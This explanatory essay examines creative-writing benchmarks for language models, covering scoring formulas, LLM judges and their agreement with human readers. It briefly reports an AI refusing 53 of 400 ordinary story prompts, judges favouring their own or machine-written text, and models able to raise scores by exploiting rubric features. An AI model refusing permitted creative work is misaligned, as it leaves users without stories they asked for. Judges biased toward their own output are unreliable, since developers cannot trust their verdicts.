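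Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's feeling can be better than another's. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both find it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume argues that objects have qualities that naturally produce certain feelings, and that some people detect those qualities better than others. A majority vote would have overruled both tasters. The tasters also disagreed with each other, though each was right about what he had noticed.

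Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of critics with strong sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience of comparing works and freedom from prejudice. Modern research modestly supports this view. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* describes one experiment in which art experts rated the complexity of artworks more consistently over time than laypeople did, and another in which sponsorship influenced experts less than laypeople. Greater consistency means that experts' verdicts contain less noise, but it doesn't prove that they are right.

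Hume's argument can be criticised as circular because it defines good art as what good critics admire, and good critics as the people who admire good art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* explains that Hume can escape the circle by using his five marks to identify critics, but someone must then judge whether a critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons. A developer who hires readers by their degrees has the same difficulty. A master's degree in writing is decent evidence of practice and comparison, but a writing programme can also teach its own prejudices. Hume relies on time to expose these, since Homer pleased Athens and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later, but a developer can't wait that long for a label.

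Even then, Hume allows for blameless differences in taste that come from temperament or from the customs of an age and country. A reader's favourite may be the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Scholars still dispute whether Hume meant real critics, who could disagree in this way, or ideal critics, who never would. If real critics set the standard, two excellent panels could label the same stories differently because one panel was thirty years older, and hiring more critics of either age wouldn't settle which labels to use.

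## How do writing benchmarks turn stories into scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Most writing benchmarks use a language model as the judge, because laboratories release new models too often to convene a panel of critics for each one. The benchmark's designer still has to choose the tasks, the scoring criteria and how to combine the scores, and these choices can change which model ranks first.

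### Thirty-two awkward requests

Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 has each model answer 32 writing prompts three times each, producing 96 pieces. The settings leave some randomness in word choice, so the three answers differ and one lucky story has less effect on the score.

*Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation, explains that the prompts target things models do badly, including humour, romance, keeping track of where people and objects are, and unusual narrators such as animals. Weaknesses make it easier for the judge to tell models apart, so the prompts aren't meant to bring out a model's best writing. A model could therefore write good ordinary stories and still rank low.

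The judge, Claude Sonnet 4 according to the guide, first grades each piece on its own against a detailed rubric. These grades give a first estimate of the model's rank. The benchmark then compares the model's pieces with those that models near that rank wrote for the same prompts.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* reproduces the instructions for these matches. The judge compares two pieces on nine criteria: character, originality, writing quality, coherence, following the prompt, atmosphere, and avoiding clichés, verbosity and gratuitous metaphor. For each criterion, it must pick a winner and give that piece one to five plus signs.

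### A worked match

Suppose story A is a strange monologue by a lighthouse and story B is a tidy tale about its keeper. On each criterion, the judge gives plus signs to the story it prefers. A gets four for originality, two each for writing quality, atmosphere and avoiding clichés, and one for character. B gets three for avoiding gratuitous metaphor and two each for coherence, following the prompt and avoiding verbosity. A wins 11 to 9. Following the prompt can earn as many plus signs as originality, so B could have won by following it more closely.

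To turn matches into a ranking, many benchmarks use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives an expected result:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating B − rating A) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of about 174 Elo points corresponds to a score difference of 1 in the earlier formula. After each match, the ratings move:

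new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

K controls how much one match can change a model's rating. If A's model starts at 1400 and B's at 1500, the expected result for A is 0.36. If A wins, with K set to 32 and a win counted as 1, A's model gains about 20 points and B's loses about the same number. A ranking that used the margin of victory could count this win as 11/20, or 0.55, and A's model would then gain only about 6 points.

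EQ-Bench rates models with Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. A new model's rating therefore moves quickly at first and hardly moves once the model is well tested. EQ-Bench also gives more weight to bigger wins. It repeats the process until the ratings settle, then rescales them so that DeepSeek-R1 has 1500 and the much smaller Ministral 3B has 200. These fixed points keep the ratings from drifting as new models join. A full evaluation costs about $10 per model.

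Plain Elo can give models different ratings when the same matches arrive in a different order, even though a model's weights, unlike a chess player's skill, don't change between matches. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues found that models' ratings stabilised only with 100 or more reorderings of the matches. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once avoids the problem because the fit doesn't depend on match order.

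A rating gap can also overstate how often one model beats another. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, training raised a small model's EQ-Bench rating by 577 points. On the chess scale, a lead of that size means winning about 97 per cent of matches. But when the researchers measured the win rate separately, using the same nine criteria, the trained model won only 69 per cent. Weighting by margin may explain much of the difference. On FictionBench, which fits Bradley–Terry to plain wins and losses, the trained model led by 181 points and won 73.9 per cent of its comparisons, as the formula predicts.

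### What the judge doesn't read

EQ-Bench runs each match in both orders and averages the results, so neither piece gains from its position. It also cuts every piece to 4,000 characters, roughly 700 words, to keep length from swaying the judge, and tells the judge not to penalise the cut. Longer pieces lose their endings, so a model that is unusually good at endings may get no credit for them in the matches.

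The criteria about verbosity and metaphor are meant to stop the judge from rewarding showy vocabulary and confusing, overly poetic prose. They also favor a plainer style, so a judge that applied them strictly might give *Moby-Dick* a low score.

The documentation lists biases that the benchmark does not correct. The judge may prefer its own writing, or the stock phrases that language models overuse, and it penalizes models that drift towards erotica. The leaderboard counts repetition and overused phrases in separate columns, and the documentation advises readers that there is no substitute for looking at the writing themselves.

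EVY's *best llms for writing*, a page from a company that sells a Mac writing assistant, lists the top EQ-Bench ratings in April 2026 as 2216 for Claude Opus 4.7, 2024 for GPT-5.5 and 1991 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. A version of Claude Sonnet was the judge, so bias toward Claude models may partly explain their first and third places.

### Ten required ingredients

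In Lech Mazur's short-story benchmark, every story must include ten assigned elements: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. In the version that *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes, stories run to 600–800 words and model judges answer 18 questions about each. Eight questions cover qualities such as plot, originality and prose, and the other ten ask whether each element belongs naturally in the story.

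The eight literary questions carry 60 per cent of the weight and the ten about elements carry 40 per cent. The calculation takes the square root of each mark, finds the weighted average of the roots, and squares the result. This penalises uneven stories slightly. If a story gets 6 out of 10 on every literary question and 10 for every element, its score is:

(0.6 × √6 + 0.4 × √10)² ≈ 7.48

An ordinary weighted average would be 7.6. A better story that handles its elements clumsily might get 8 on the literary questions and 6 for the elements. Its overall score would be about 7.17, lower than the duller story's.

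The benchmark therefore counts following instructions as a large part of literary quality. Working a compass, a beekeeper and the idea of forgiveness naturally into 700 words takes skill, which commissioned writers also need. But a model can raise its score this way without improving much at other aspects of writing. The small model from *Rubric Curriculum RL* improved from 77.0 to 80.9 out of 100 with GPT-5.2 as the only judge, with particularly strong gains on the required elements.

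An earlier version of the benchmark used seven models as judges. They graded 500 stories from each contestant on 16 questions, and the reported score was the average, according to *Lech Mazur Writing*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but it can't remove a preference that all seven share.

A high score on a writing benchmark may also reflect general ability. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) compared models' results on writing benchmarks with their results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.47 for Mazur's benchmark, 0.77 for EQ-Bench and 0.87 for the creative writing section of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Chatbot Arena had the highest correlation and uses human votes, so model judges can't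 be the only cause. More capable models may write better, or readers may reward coherence and following instructions because those are easy to notice.

### Criteria written for each request

WritingBench, from 2025, covers many kinds of professional and practical writing as well as literary work. One rubric would not suit both a legal notice and a love poem well, so a language model writes five criteria for each request. A judge then scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion.

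When a model writes criteria for each request, a request for a eulogy might produce a criterion about honouring the dead woman's work as a nurse, which wouldn't be in a general rubric. But the model writes the criteria before it has seen any responses, so a eulogy that succeeded through an unexpected joke might get no credit for it. Tailored criteria also tend to restate the request, so they measure how well a response does what the user asked, which matters much less in a poem than in a legal notice.

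### Four thousand web novels

*WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compares models with human authors, whereas other benchmarks compare models only with one another. It places 24 models on a scale built from 4,000 popular Chinese web novels. A model summarised ten consecutive chapters of each novel, and the 24 models then wrote chapters from the summaries for 100 of the novels. DeepSeek-V3 scored both the human and the model-written chapters from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

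The researchers combined the eight marks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the novels differ. The weights were all between 11.5 and 13.8 per cent, so the result is close to a simple average. They then converted each total into the percentage of web novels that scored no higher.

To check the top of the scale, the researchers scored the first ten chapters of 25 novels that won the Mao Dun prize, one of China's main literary awards. The novels scored high, as expected. The check would be more convincing with unknown books of similar quality, because DeepSeek-V3's training data may have included the prize-winners and discussion of their reputations.

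Ten of the 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above the 96th percentile of web novels, with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B first at 99.9. The researchers conclude that the leading models have reached the level of top web novels, but the comparison favoured the models. Their instructions listed the eight qualities the judge would score, while the human novelists had no such list and were writing for readers. The models also received a plot from a published novel, so they had little need to invent one.

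Two of the marks reward quantity. One depends on how many metaphors and other literary devices a story uses, as well as how good they are, and the other on how often it includes sensory description. The models' average marks ranged from 1.99 to 4.52 for literary devices and from 2.22 to 4.59 for sensory detail, but only from 2.81 to 3.70 for balance among the characters, which includes psychological depth. A model could therefore climb the ranking much further by adding imagery than by deepening its characters. EQ-Bench's judge, by contrast, would mark the extra imagery down if it seemed gratuitous.

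### Changing the judge

When Lin, Zheng and Wang replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the ranking of the 24 models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.986). This agreement is reassuring, but the models ranged from the 8th to the 99.9th percentile, and any competent judge should put such different models in roughly the same order.

Closer contests are harder to judge. In 2026, *Rubric Curriculum RL* tested three versions of the small model Qwen3-4B on EQ-Bench with three different judges. The versions were the original model, one trained against a fixed rubric, and one trained against a rubric that gained criteria during training. Each cell lists the figures in that order, and the original's rating is set at 1000 for every judge.

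| Judge | Ratings from matches | Rubric scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1000, 1210, 1577 | 45.4, 48.5, 50.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1000, 1051, 1105 | 40.8, 41.1, 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1000, 1326, 1524 | 51.2, 55.0, 58.1 |

All three judges ranked the versions in the same order in the matches, but the third version's lead over the original was more than five times as large with GPT-5.2 as with Claude. Claude preferred the third version in the matches but scored it lowest on the rubric. The judges also differed in severity, with DeepSeek giving the original model about ten points more than Claude did. A rubric score of 50 would be good from one judge and poor from another, so a score is nearly useless unless the judge is named.

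### When the best models tie

The judge in EQ-Bench's previous version could no longer tell the strongest models apart. Rubric scores have a ceiling, and as models improve, more of their stories meet every criterion. The remaining differences between models then become smaller than the random variation between stories. Suppose a model's 96 marks typically vary by 10 points from its average. The average is then uncertain by about 1 point, and a gap of less than about 3 points between two such models could easily be due to chance. Claude's three rubric scores in the table span only 1.1 points, so their reversed order may also be due to chance.

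FictionBench compares 40 pairs of stories and has GPT-5.2 judge each pair seven times, for 280 judgements. The repeats reduce the effect of the judge's inconsistency, but not the uncertainty from using only 40 pairs. A win rate of 74 per cent in a single run has a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with 5 points if all 280 judgements came from different pairs.

WebNovelBench also has a ceiling. Nine models were between the 98th and 100th percentiles, so a much better writer could hardly have scored higher. The researchers suggest adding better books to the comparison.

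In response, EQ-Bench's third version introduced harder prompts and head-to-head matches, which have no maximum score. Mazur made a similar change in April 2026. He archived his old ratings and began ranking models by having several models compare stories with the same ten elements. GPT-5.4 took the top two places at different reasoning settings, and Claude Opus 4.7 came third. Claude had refused 53 of 400 story prompts. The ranking leaves out these refusals, which is a fair way to judge its prose but doesn't reflect how often users would get no story.

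Even with the same matches, the choice of formula affected that ranking. Mazur uses a Thurstone model, which assumes that the quality of each model's stories follows a bell curve around an average, and takes account of the size of each win. In the Bradley–Terry ratings he also publishes for reference, Claude Opus 4.7 moves up to second and Ernie 5 falls from 17th of 23 to joint last. Ernie probably lost every match it played, and Bradley–Terry sets no lower limit on the rating of a model that never wins.

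Longer pieces can also help tell good models apart, because they leave more room for contradictions and tiresome habits. In EQ-Bench's separate long-form ranking, according to *WebNovelBench*, each model writes 12 stories of eight chapters, and the judge applies 14 criteria. With so few stories, though, one good or bad plot can noticeably change a model's score.

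## How well do model judges match human verdicts on writing?

Most writing benchmarks are only as reliable as the model that judges the writing. Researchers test a judge by giving it pairs of texts that people have already compared and counting how often it picks the same winner. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and general-purpose models sometimes do little better. Models trained to judge writing can do much better, but what they learn depends on whose verdicts they learn from. One well-known judge learned from Reddit votes and another from edits by professional writers, and they are good at different things.

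### Votes from Reddit

The stories in *LitBench* come from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people post premises, others answer with short stories, and readers vote. Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality because older stories have had longer to collect votes. *LitBench* therefore keeps a pair of stories only if the more popular one is also newer. It also drops stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with nearly equal totals.

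Length was also a problem, because the longer story won in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs. The researchers sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length, then discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, so that a judge that always picked the longer story would score about 50 per cent. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent ones for testing.

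Discarding some of the training data improved the results. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs selected without the timing rule levelled off at about 65 per cent accuracy. When trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but not the length rule, it reached about 70 per cent but usually chose the longer story.

The best judge trained on the clean pairs agreed with the votes 78 per cent of the time. Among judges without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73 per cent, while a Llama model about the same size as the best trained judge reached only 58 per cent. *UniCreative* (2026) later reached 80.7 per cent with a judge that writes its own criteria for each request.

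These figures measure how well a judge predicts one forum's taste. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. In one winning story, written to a 50-word limit, a singer pulls back velvet curtains and performs to thunderous applause, then pours shampoo and washes her hair. A simple statistical model with 32 features predicted 61 per cent of the votes. It scored stories higher for dwelling on a character's inner thoughts and lower for long stretches of world-building. Many editors would share those preferences, but Reddit votes can also depend on an author's following.

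The researchers also tested their judge on machine-written stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, had the judge pick the best and worst of each batch, and showed both to readers recruited online. The readers preferred the story the judge had picked as best only 56.4 per cent of the time. *LitBench* presents this result as validation, although the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. The low agreement may be partly due to the readers, because general readers agree so little with one another that even a perfect judge would often fail to match them. The stories may also have been too similar, because they all came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

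### Edits by professional writers

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used LAMP, a collection of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that professional writers edited. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The edits also imply a preference for the edited version, since the writers presumably thought their changes were improvements.

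The researchers trained the judges on 1,000 of these pairs, with four exercises per pair. The judge picked the better version twice, once with the draft shown first and once with it shown second, and predicted a score for each version. The most accurate judge was a small model that processes text but can't generate it. It beat judges built on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, perhaps because the researchers adjusted only a small part of the larger model.

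Edits are good training data because both versions of a paragraph have much the same content, so the judge has to choose between them on their prose rather than their plot or subject. But it learns very little about whether the plot was worth telling, and since the paragraphs are only 150 to 400 words long, it learns nothing about what makes a whole story coherent.

Nine professional writers then tested the judge. An editing model produced 20 revisions of each of 100 machine-written drafts, and the judge scored them. For each draft, three of the writers ranked the original, a random revision and the revision the judge scored highest. The highest-scored revision had an average rank of 1.58 (1 is best), against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the original.

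Overall, the judge agreed with the writers on 66 per cent of preferences. Agreement rose with the gap between the judge's scores, from 55 per cent when they were within half a point to 72.2 per cent when they differed by more than one point and 80 per cent when they differed by more than three. A developer could therefore trust the judge's preference when its scores are far apart and ignore it when they are close. The overall figure is respectable, because two experts comparing prompted models' writing with human writing agree only about 70 per cent of the time.

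### Taste or detection?

Chakrabarty and colleagues also built the Writing Quality Benchmark, which combines 4,729 judgements from five collections. The table shows the percentage of human verdicts each judge agreed with. "Stories" are the magazine and machine stories from *Art or Artifice?*, and "edits" are LAMP paragraphs kept out of training. The bottom row comes from *LitBench*, whose researchers ran their own judge on the same five sets.

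| Judge | Human against machine | Stories | Edits | Two human writers | Chatbot arena votes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on edits | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| AI-text detector | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 25.8 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
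| Judge trained on Reddit votes | 50.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 66.8 | 53.8 | 53.1 |

The judge trained on edits leads o3 by ten points on average, but much of that lead comes from the first column. The commercial detector Pangram, which only estimates whether a machine wrote a text, gets a perfect score in that column, so the human text must be the right answer in nearly every pair there. Pangram's average is also higher than every general-purpose model's in the test.

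Reversing GPT-4o's choices would raise its score from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent, so it must be telling the two kinds of text apart almost as reliably as the detector does, but usually choosing the machine's.

Without the first column, the judge trained on edits averages 67.9 per cent and o3 averages 63.5. The trained judge also has an advantage in the edits column, because those paragraphs come from the same collection as its training data. Without that column as well, o3 leads by 70.8 to 66.3, mainly because it predicts arena votes better.

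Only the column for two human writers contains no machine prose. It uses passages by award-winning authors and imitations of them by writing students. On these pairs, the judge trained on edits scores about the same as o3, o1 and the judge trained on Reddit votes. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is at least five points, so the four are effectively tied. The general-purpose models may also have recognised some of the award-winning authors' passages.

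The judge trained on edits does more than detect machine-written text, though. On pairs of machine-written paragraphs and their edited versions, it scores 72.6 per cent and the detector scores 56.5, so the judge has learned something about which changes improve a machine's paragraph. The judge trained on Reddit votes scores close to 50 per cent on the same pairs. Its training stories were posted before 2023, so it had little exposure to the habits that the professional writers were correcting.

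This makes the judge trained on edits useful for polishing a model's prose, where all the writing to be compared is machine-written. The evidence that it can choose between two good human writers is much weaker. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to extend it by adding 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5. The new version gave passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with medians between 4.8 and 6.6 for models writing from brief prompts.

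I would not read much literary judgement into that gap.

The researchers based the scores on each author's standing instead of asking experts to grade each paragraph. They also gave every added human paragraph at least 7.5, so the judge could have learned simply to score human writing highly.

This shortcut may be even easier for newer judges. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest current models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. A late-2026 model could therefore do well on pairs of human and machine texts without having better taste than o3.

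*Beyond Correctness* (2025) removes easy clues from its 1,800 pairs of texts, in English and Chinese, by excluding factual and grammatical errors and large differences in length. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 professional evaluators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of training. Standard reward models agreed with them on 52.7 per cent of pairs and untrained model judges on 53.9 per cent, both close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Reward models that reasoned in writing before deciding reached 81.8 per cent, which suggests that the evaluators' preferences were predictable even without those clues.

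### What judges like too much

Some of the disagreement between model judges and people is systematic. In an example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a language model compared its own paragraph about a restaurant dinner with one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature. The model rated its own higher, describing it as more streamlined and emotionally deeper.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured self-preference in eight judges, including Claude Opus 5, that ranked models' answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. This may not hold for fiction. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that judges shared a preference for machine writing in general and had no detectable extra preference for their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that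 telling a judge who wrote a text can also push its scores in either direction.

Model judges' general bias towards machine writing shows up clearly in ratings of short stories. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories from Reddit and 100 from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 readers and a Llama 3.3 judge rated them on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The readers saw little difference, and rated the machine stories clearly higher only for authenticity and elaboration. Llama rated the machine stories higher on all 11 qualities, and this wasn't a bias towards its own writing, because it had written none of the stories.

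Model judges also tend to favour longer texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of articles, and the longer summary won about 74 per cent of the decided pairs, though winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. Longer summaries may contain more of the article, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested answers with added filler. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for padding, a Llama judge scored +0.44 and a Claude judge −0.12. The bias therefore depends on the judge, and the Reddit votes show that people have it too.

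Model judges can mistake ornament for creativity. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration (vivid description and rich detail) and had no detectable relation to its scores for surprise. The readers' creativity ratings were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. Penalising ornament can make weak, plain prose score too highly. *POLARIS* (2026), a study of long stories, describes a rubric with a heavily weighted penalty for "forced poetry". Plain or repetitive prose contains no forced metaphors, so it earned nearly full marks on that criterion and could get a high total without being good.

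A judge's opinion of one quality can also affect its scores for others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges give similar scores across criteria even when a text is objectively weaker on some of them, and that the tendency is strong in creative writing. Tutone and colleagues saw the same problem in early trials, so they asked about each quality in a separate prompt. The judge still gave all 100 machine stories full marks for six qualities, including originality and creativity, so those scores couldn't be used to separate good machine stories from bad ones. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a milder form of the problem, rarely giving a 1 or 2 out of 5 for novelty.

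### Measuring creativity without a judge

Researchers have also tried to calculate creativity directly from the text, without a judge. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text consists of word sequences that don't already appear on the web. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, its correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model, did no better. Unusual wording may be fresh or just confusing, and readers found the less predictable stories slightly less effective (a correlation of −0.23).

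The Llama judge was only slightly more useful. On the human stories, its rank correlation with readers was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, perhaps because the amount of detail in a story is easy to see.

These low figures are partly due to the human ratings, because each story had only 2.2 on average, too few to establish how creative readers in general would find it. Also, 91 per cent of the readers were native Italian speakers who could choose to read the stories in Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories. Some readers may therefore have compared machine-written stories with machine translations of human ones, which could hide differences in style.

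Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had more reliable human ratings because five people scored each of 200 short Persian literary texts. They compared these scores with those of seven model judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the human-written texts, the average correlation was 0.40 for originality, 0.20 for emotion and only 0.07 for attractiveness. Simple calculations based on vocabulary and novelty matched or beat the best judge for originality, fluency and elaboration, and cost much less. However, the texts were often a single sentence, and these calculations are unlikely to work as well for a whole story.

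### Advertising ideas

A judge that often gets individual pairs wrong could still rank models correctly, because random errors cancel out over thousands of pairs. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) tested this. In the study, 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy made 11,012 blind comparisons between 16 models' ideas for 100 brands. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs under three sets of instructions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

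Correlations between the judges' rankings of the models and the professionals' rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. The correlation was highest when Claude judged unconventional campaign ideas with instructions adapted from EQ-Bench, and lowest when Gemini judged short observations about customers and products with instructions to reward surprise. No judge was best throughout, so a developer couldn't pick one and rely on it.

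Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges can't replace experts, but the professionals' rankings were unusually hard to match. Their favourite model would beat their least favourite only about 61 per cent of the time, so a second panel might well rank the models differently. American professionals ranked o3 first, while Australians and Britons tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. Like the Americans, the model judges often placed o3 near the top, so they might have agreed more with an all-American panel.

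### Newer judges and newer stories

Developers have since replaced most of the judges in these tests, and newer ones could be better, but progress is modest, at least among smaller models. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly available reward models, which agreed with 57 to 70 per cent of the verdicts in *LitBench* and 53 to 59 per cent of the arena votes in the Writing Quality Benchmark. They then trained a Gemma model with 12 billion weights on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with written human critiques. Its agreement rose from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent on *LitBench* and from 59.6 to 65.2 per cent on the arena votes.

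Training can also damage a judge. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked small open models which of two stories was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that the base models had passed. On scrambled text, some trained judges always chose the option in the same position, regardless of its content. Even adding "creative" to the question can therefore matter, so developers should test a judge with the exact question it will answer.

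A judge that has passed a careful test can still fail on new stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge that combined several Llama and Qwen models. On an older collection of stories, its scores correlated at 0.64 with readers' average ratings. The researchers then gave it 60 new pairs, each with one story from GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 and one from an older or less reasoning-focused model by the same company. The judge preferred the GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 story in 59 of the 60 pairs, but seven students of English and psychology gave those stories only 55 per cent of their votes.

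The students disagreed so much among themselves (their average alpha was 0.07) that no judge could have matched all of them. But a good judge should have found some of these pairs close, or preferred the other story more than once. Sentence length may partly explain this judge's preferences. It gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two DeepSeek models' sentences were about equally long.

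A more recent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts in tests for *POLARIS*. It scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 83.0 and GPT-5.4-mini at 74.9 on a rubric, but chose Opus in only 9 per cent of pairwise comparisons. At least one of these verdicts must be a poor guide to quality, and a developer who had used only one method would not have noticed the conflict.

The most encouraging result for a late-2026 judge concerns research ideas rather than fiction. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on qualities such as novelty and importance. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and the scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. For the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation was 0.43, so stronger models seem to be better judges, at least of research ideas. But GPT-6 Astra had generated all 72 ideas, so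 the experiment couldn't test whether it still prefers a machine's work to a person's.

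## Why might a few expert examples not be enough?

A model trained on a few of a good editor's decisions to accept or reject stories may learn something quite different from what an apprentice would learn by watching the editor make them. The decisions may fit several standards at once, and they leave out most of the editor's reasons. Another editor might have decided differently, and a verdict on a whole story doesn't identify the sentences that earned it. Some researchers are less worried, because they think a pretrained model has already learned what good editors like and needs only a few examples to bring it out.

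### Six pairs of sentences

Suppose a developer wants to train a judge of prose on one editor's choices, and she makes these six.

| Pair | The editor's choice | The sentence she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The undertaker had buttoned Dad's cardigan wrongly. | Grief lay over the chapel like a great velvet curtain. |
| 2 | She had set two places again. | Her loneliness was an endless, aching ocean of silence. |
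| 3 | He counted the tip twice and kept a coin back. | Greed flickered in his eyes like a dark and hungry flame. |
| 4 | In August the dog still waited outside the school. | Summer was a golden symphony of longing, laughter and bittersweet loss. |
| 5 | His father introduced him by his brother's name. | The wound of his father's neglect bled silently through the years. |
| 6 | The fog came up the street like a bailiff, taking the cars first and then the houses. | It was foggy and he couldn't see the houses. |

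In each of the first five pairs, the editor picked the sentence that was plainer, shorter and free of metaphor. Her actual reason was that it gives the reader something precise to notice. Any of these four preferences would explain her five choices, so a model can't tell from the choices alone which one she used. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A judge that had learned to prefer plain or short sentences would get the sixth pair wrong, because there she picked a long sentence with a simile.

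Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two reward models can fit the first five pairs equally well and still disagree about the sixth. Suppose a reward model gives each sentence a score of a × plainness + b × precision, where a and b are learned weights. Suppose also that in each of the first five pairs, the editor's choice is one unit plainer and one unit more precise than the alternative, so it scores a + b higher. A model with a = 3 and b = 0 gives her choice a probability of 95 per cent, and so does a model with a = 0 and b = 3. In the sixth pair, her choice is one unit more precise but one unit less plain, so the difference in score is b − a. The model that weights only plainness now gives her choice a probability of 5 per cent, while the model that weights only precision still gives it 95 per cent.

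Training won't necessarily settle on the worse model. If the weights on plainness and precision both start at zero and grow at the same rate, the model gives her sixth choice a probability of 50 per cent. But plainness is probably easier to detect than precision. If differences in plainness are twice as large in the model's representation, the weight on plainness grows twice as fast. By the time the model gives each of her first five choices a probability of 95 per cent, it gives her sixth choice only 14 per cent.

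Coincidence can mislead a model too. A feature unrelated to quality has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the editor's choice in all five pairs, so about 31 out of 1,000 such features would do so by chance. With 20 pairs, the chance for each feature falls to about one in a million. More pairs therefore quickly rule out coincidences, but they don't help with a feature that accompanies good work throughout the collection. Even 5,000 pairs like the first five would leave plainness and precision just as hard to tell apart.

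Real preference data has several such features at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people tend to prefer both longer and more flattering answers, and warns that correcting for one feature can make a model rely more on others. Length is also sometimes part of what makes an answer good. In one result the paper cites, balancing the training data by length weakened the link between length and reward, but it also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on requests where people preferred the longer answer.

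Demonstrations can also teach the wrong rule. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a fine-tuning example for Tülu 3, an open model, in which a parent asks how to get a child excited about reading and the answer is a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". The trained model produced unwanted fiction about 8 per cent of the time on simple questions of this kind.

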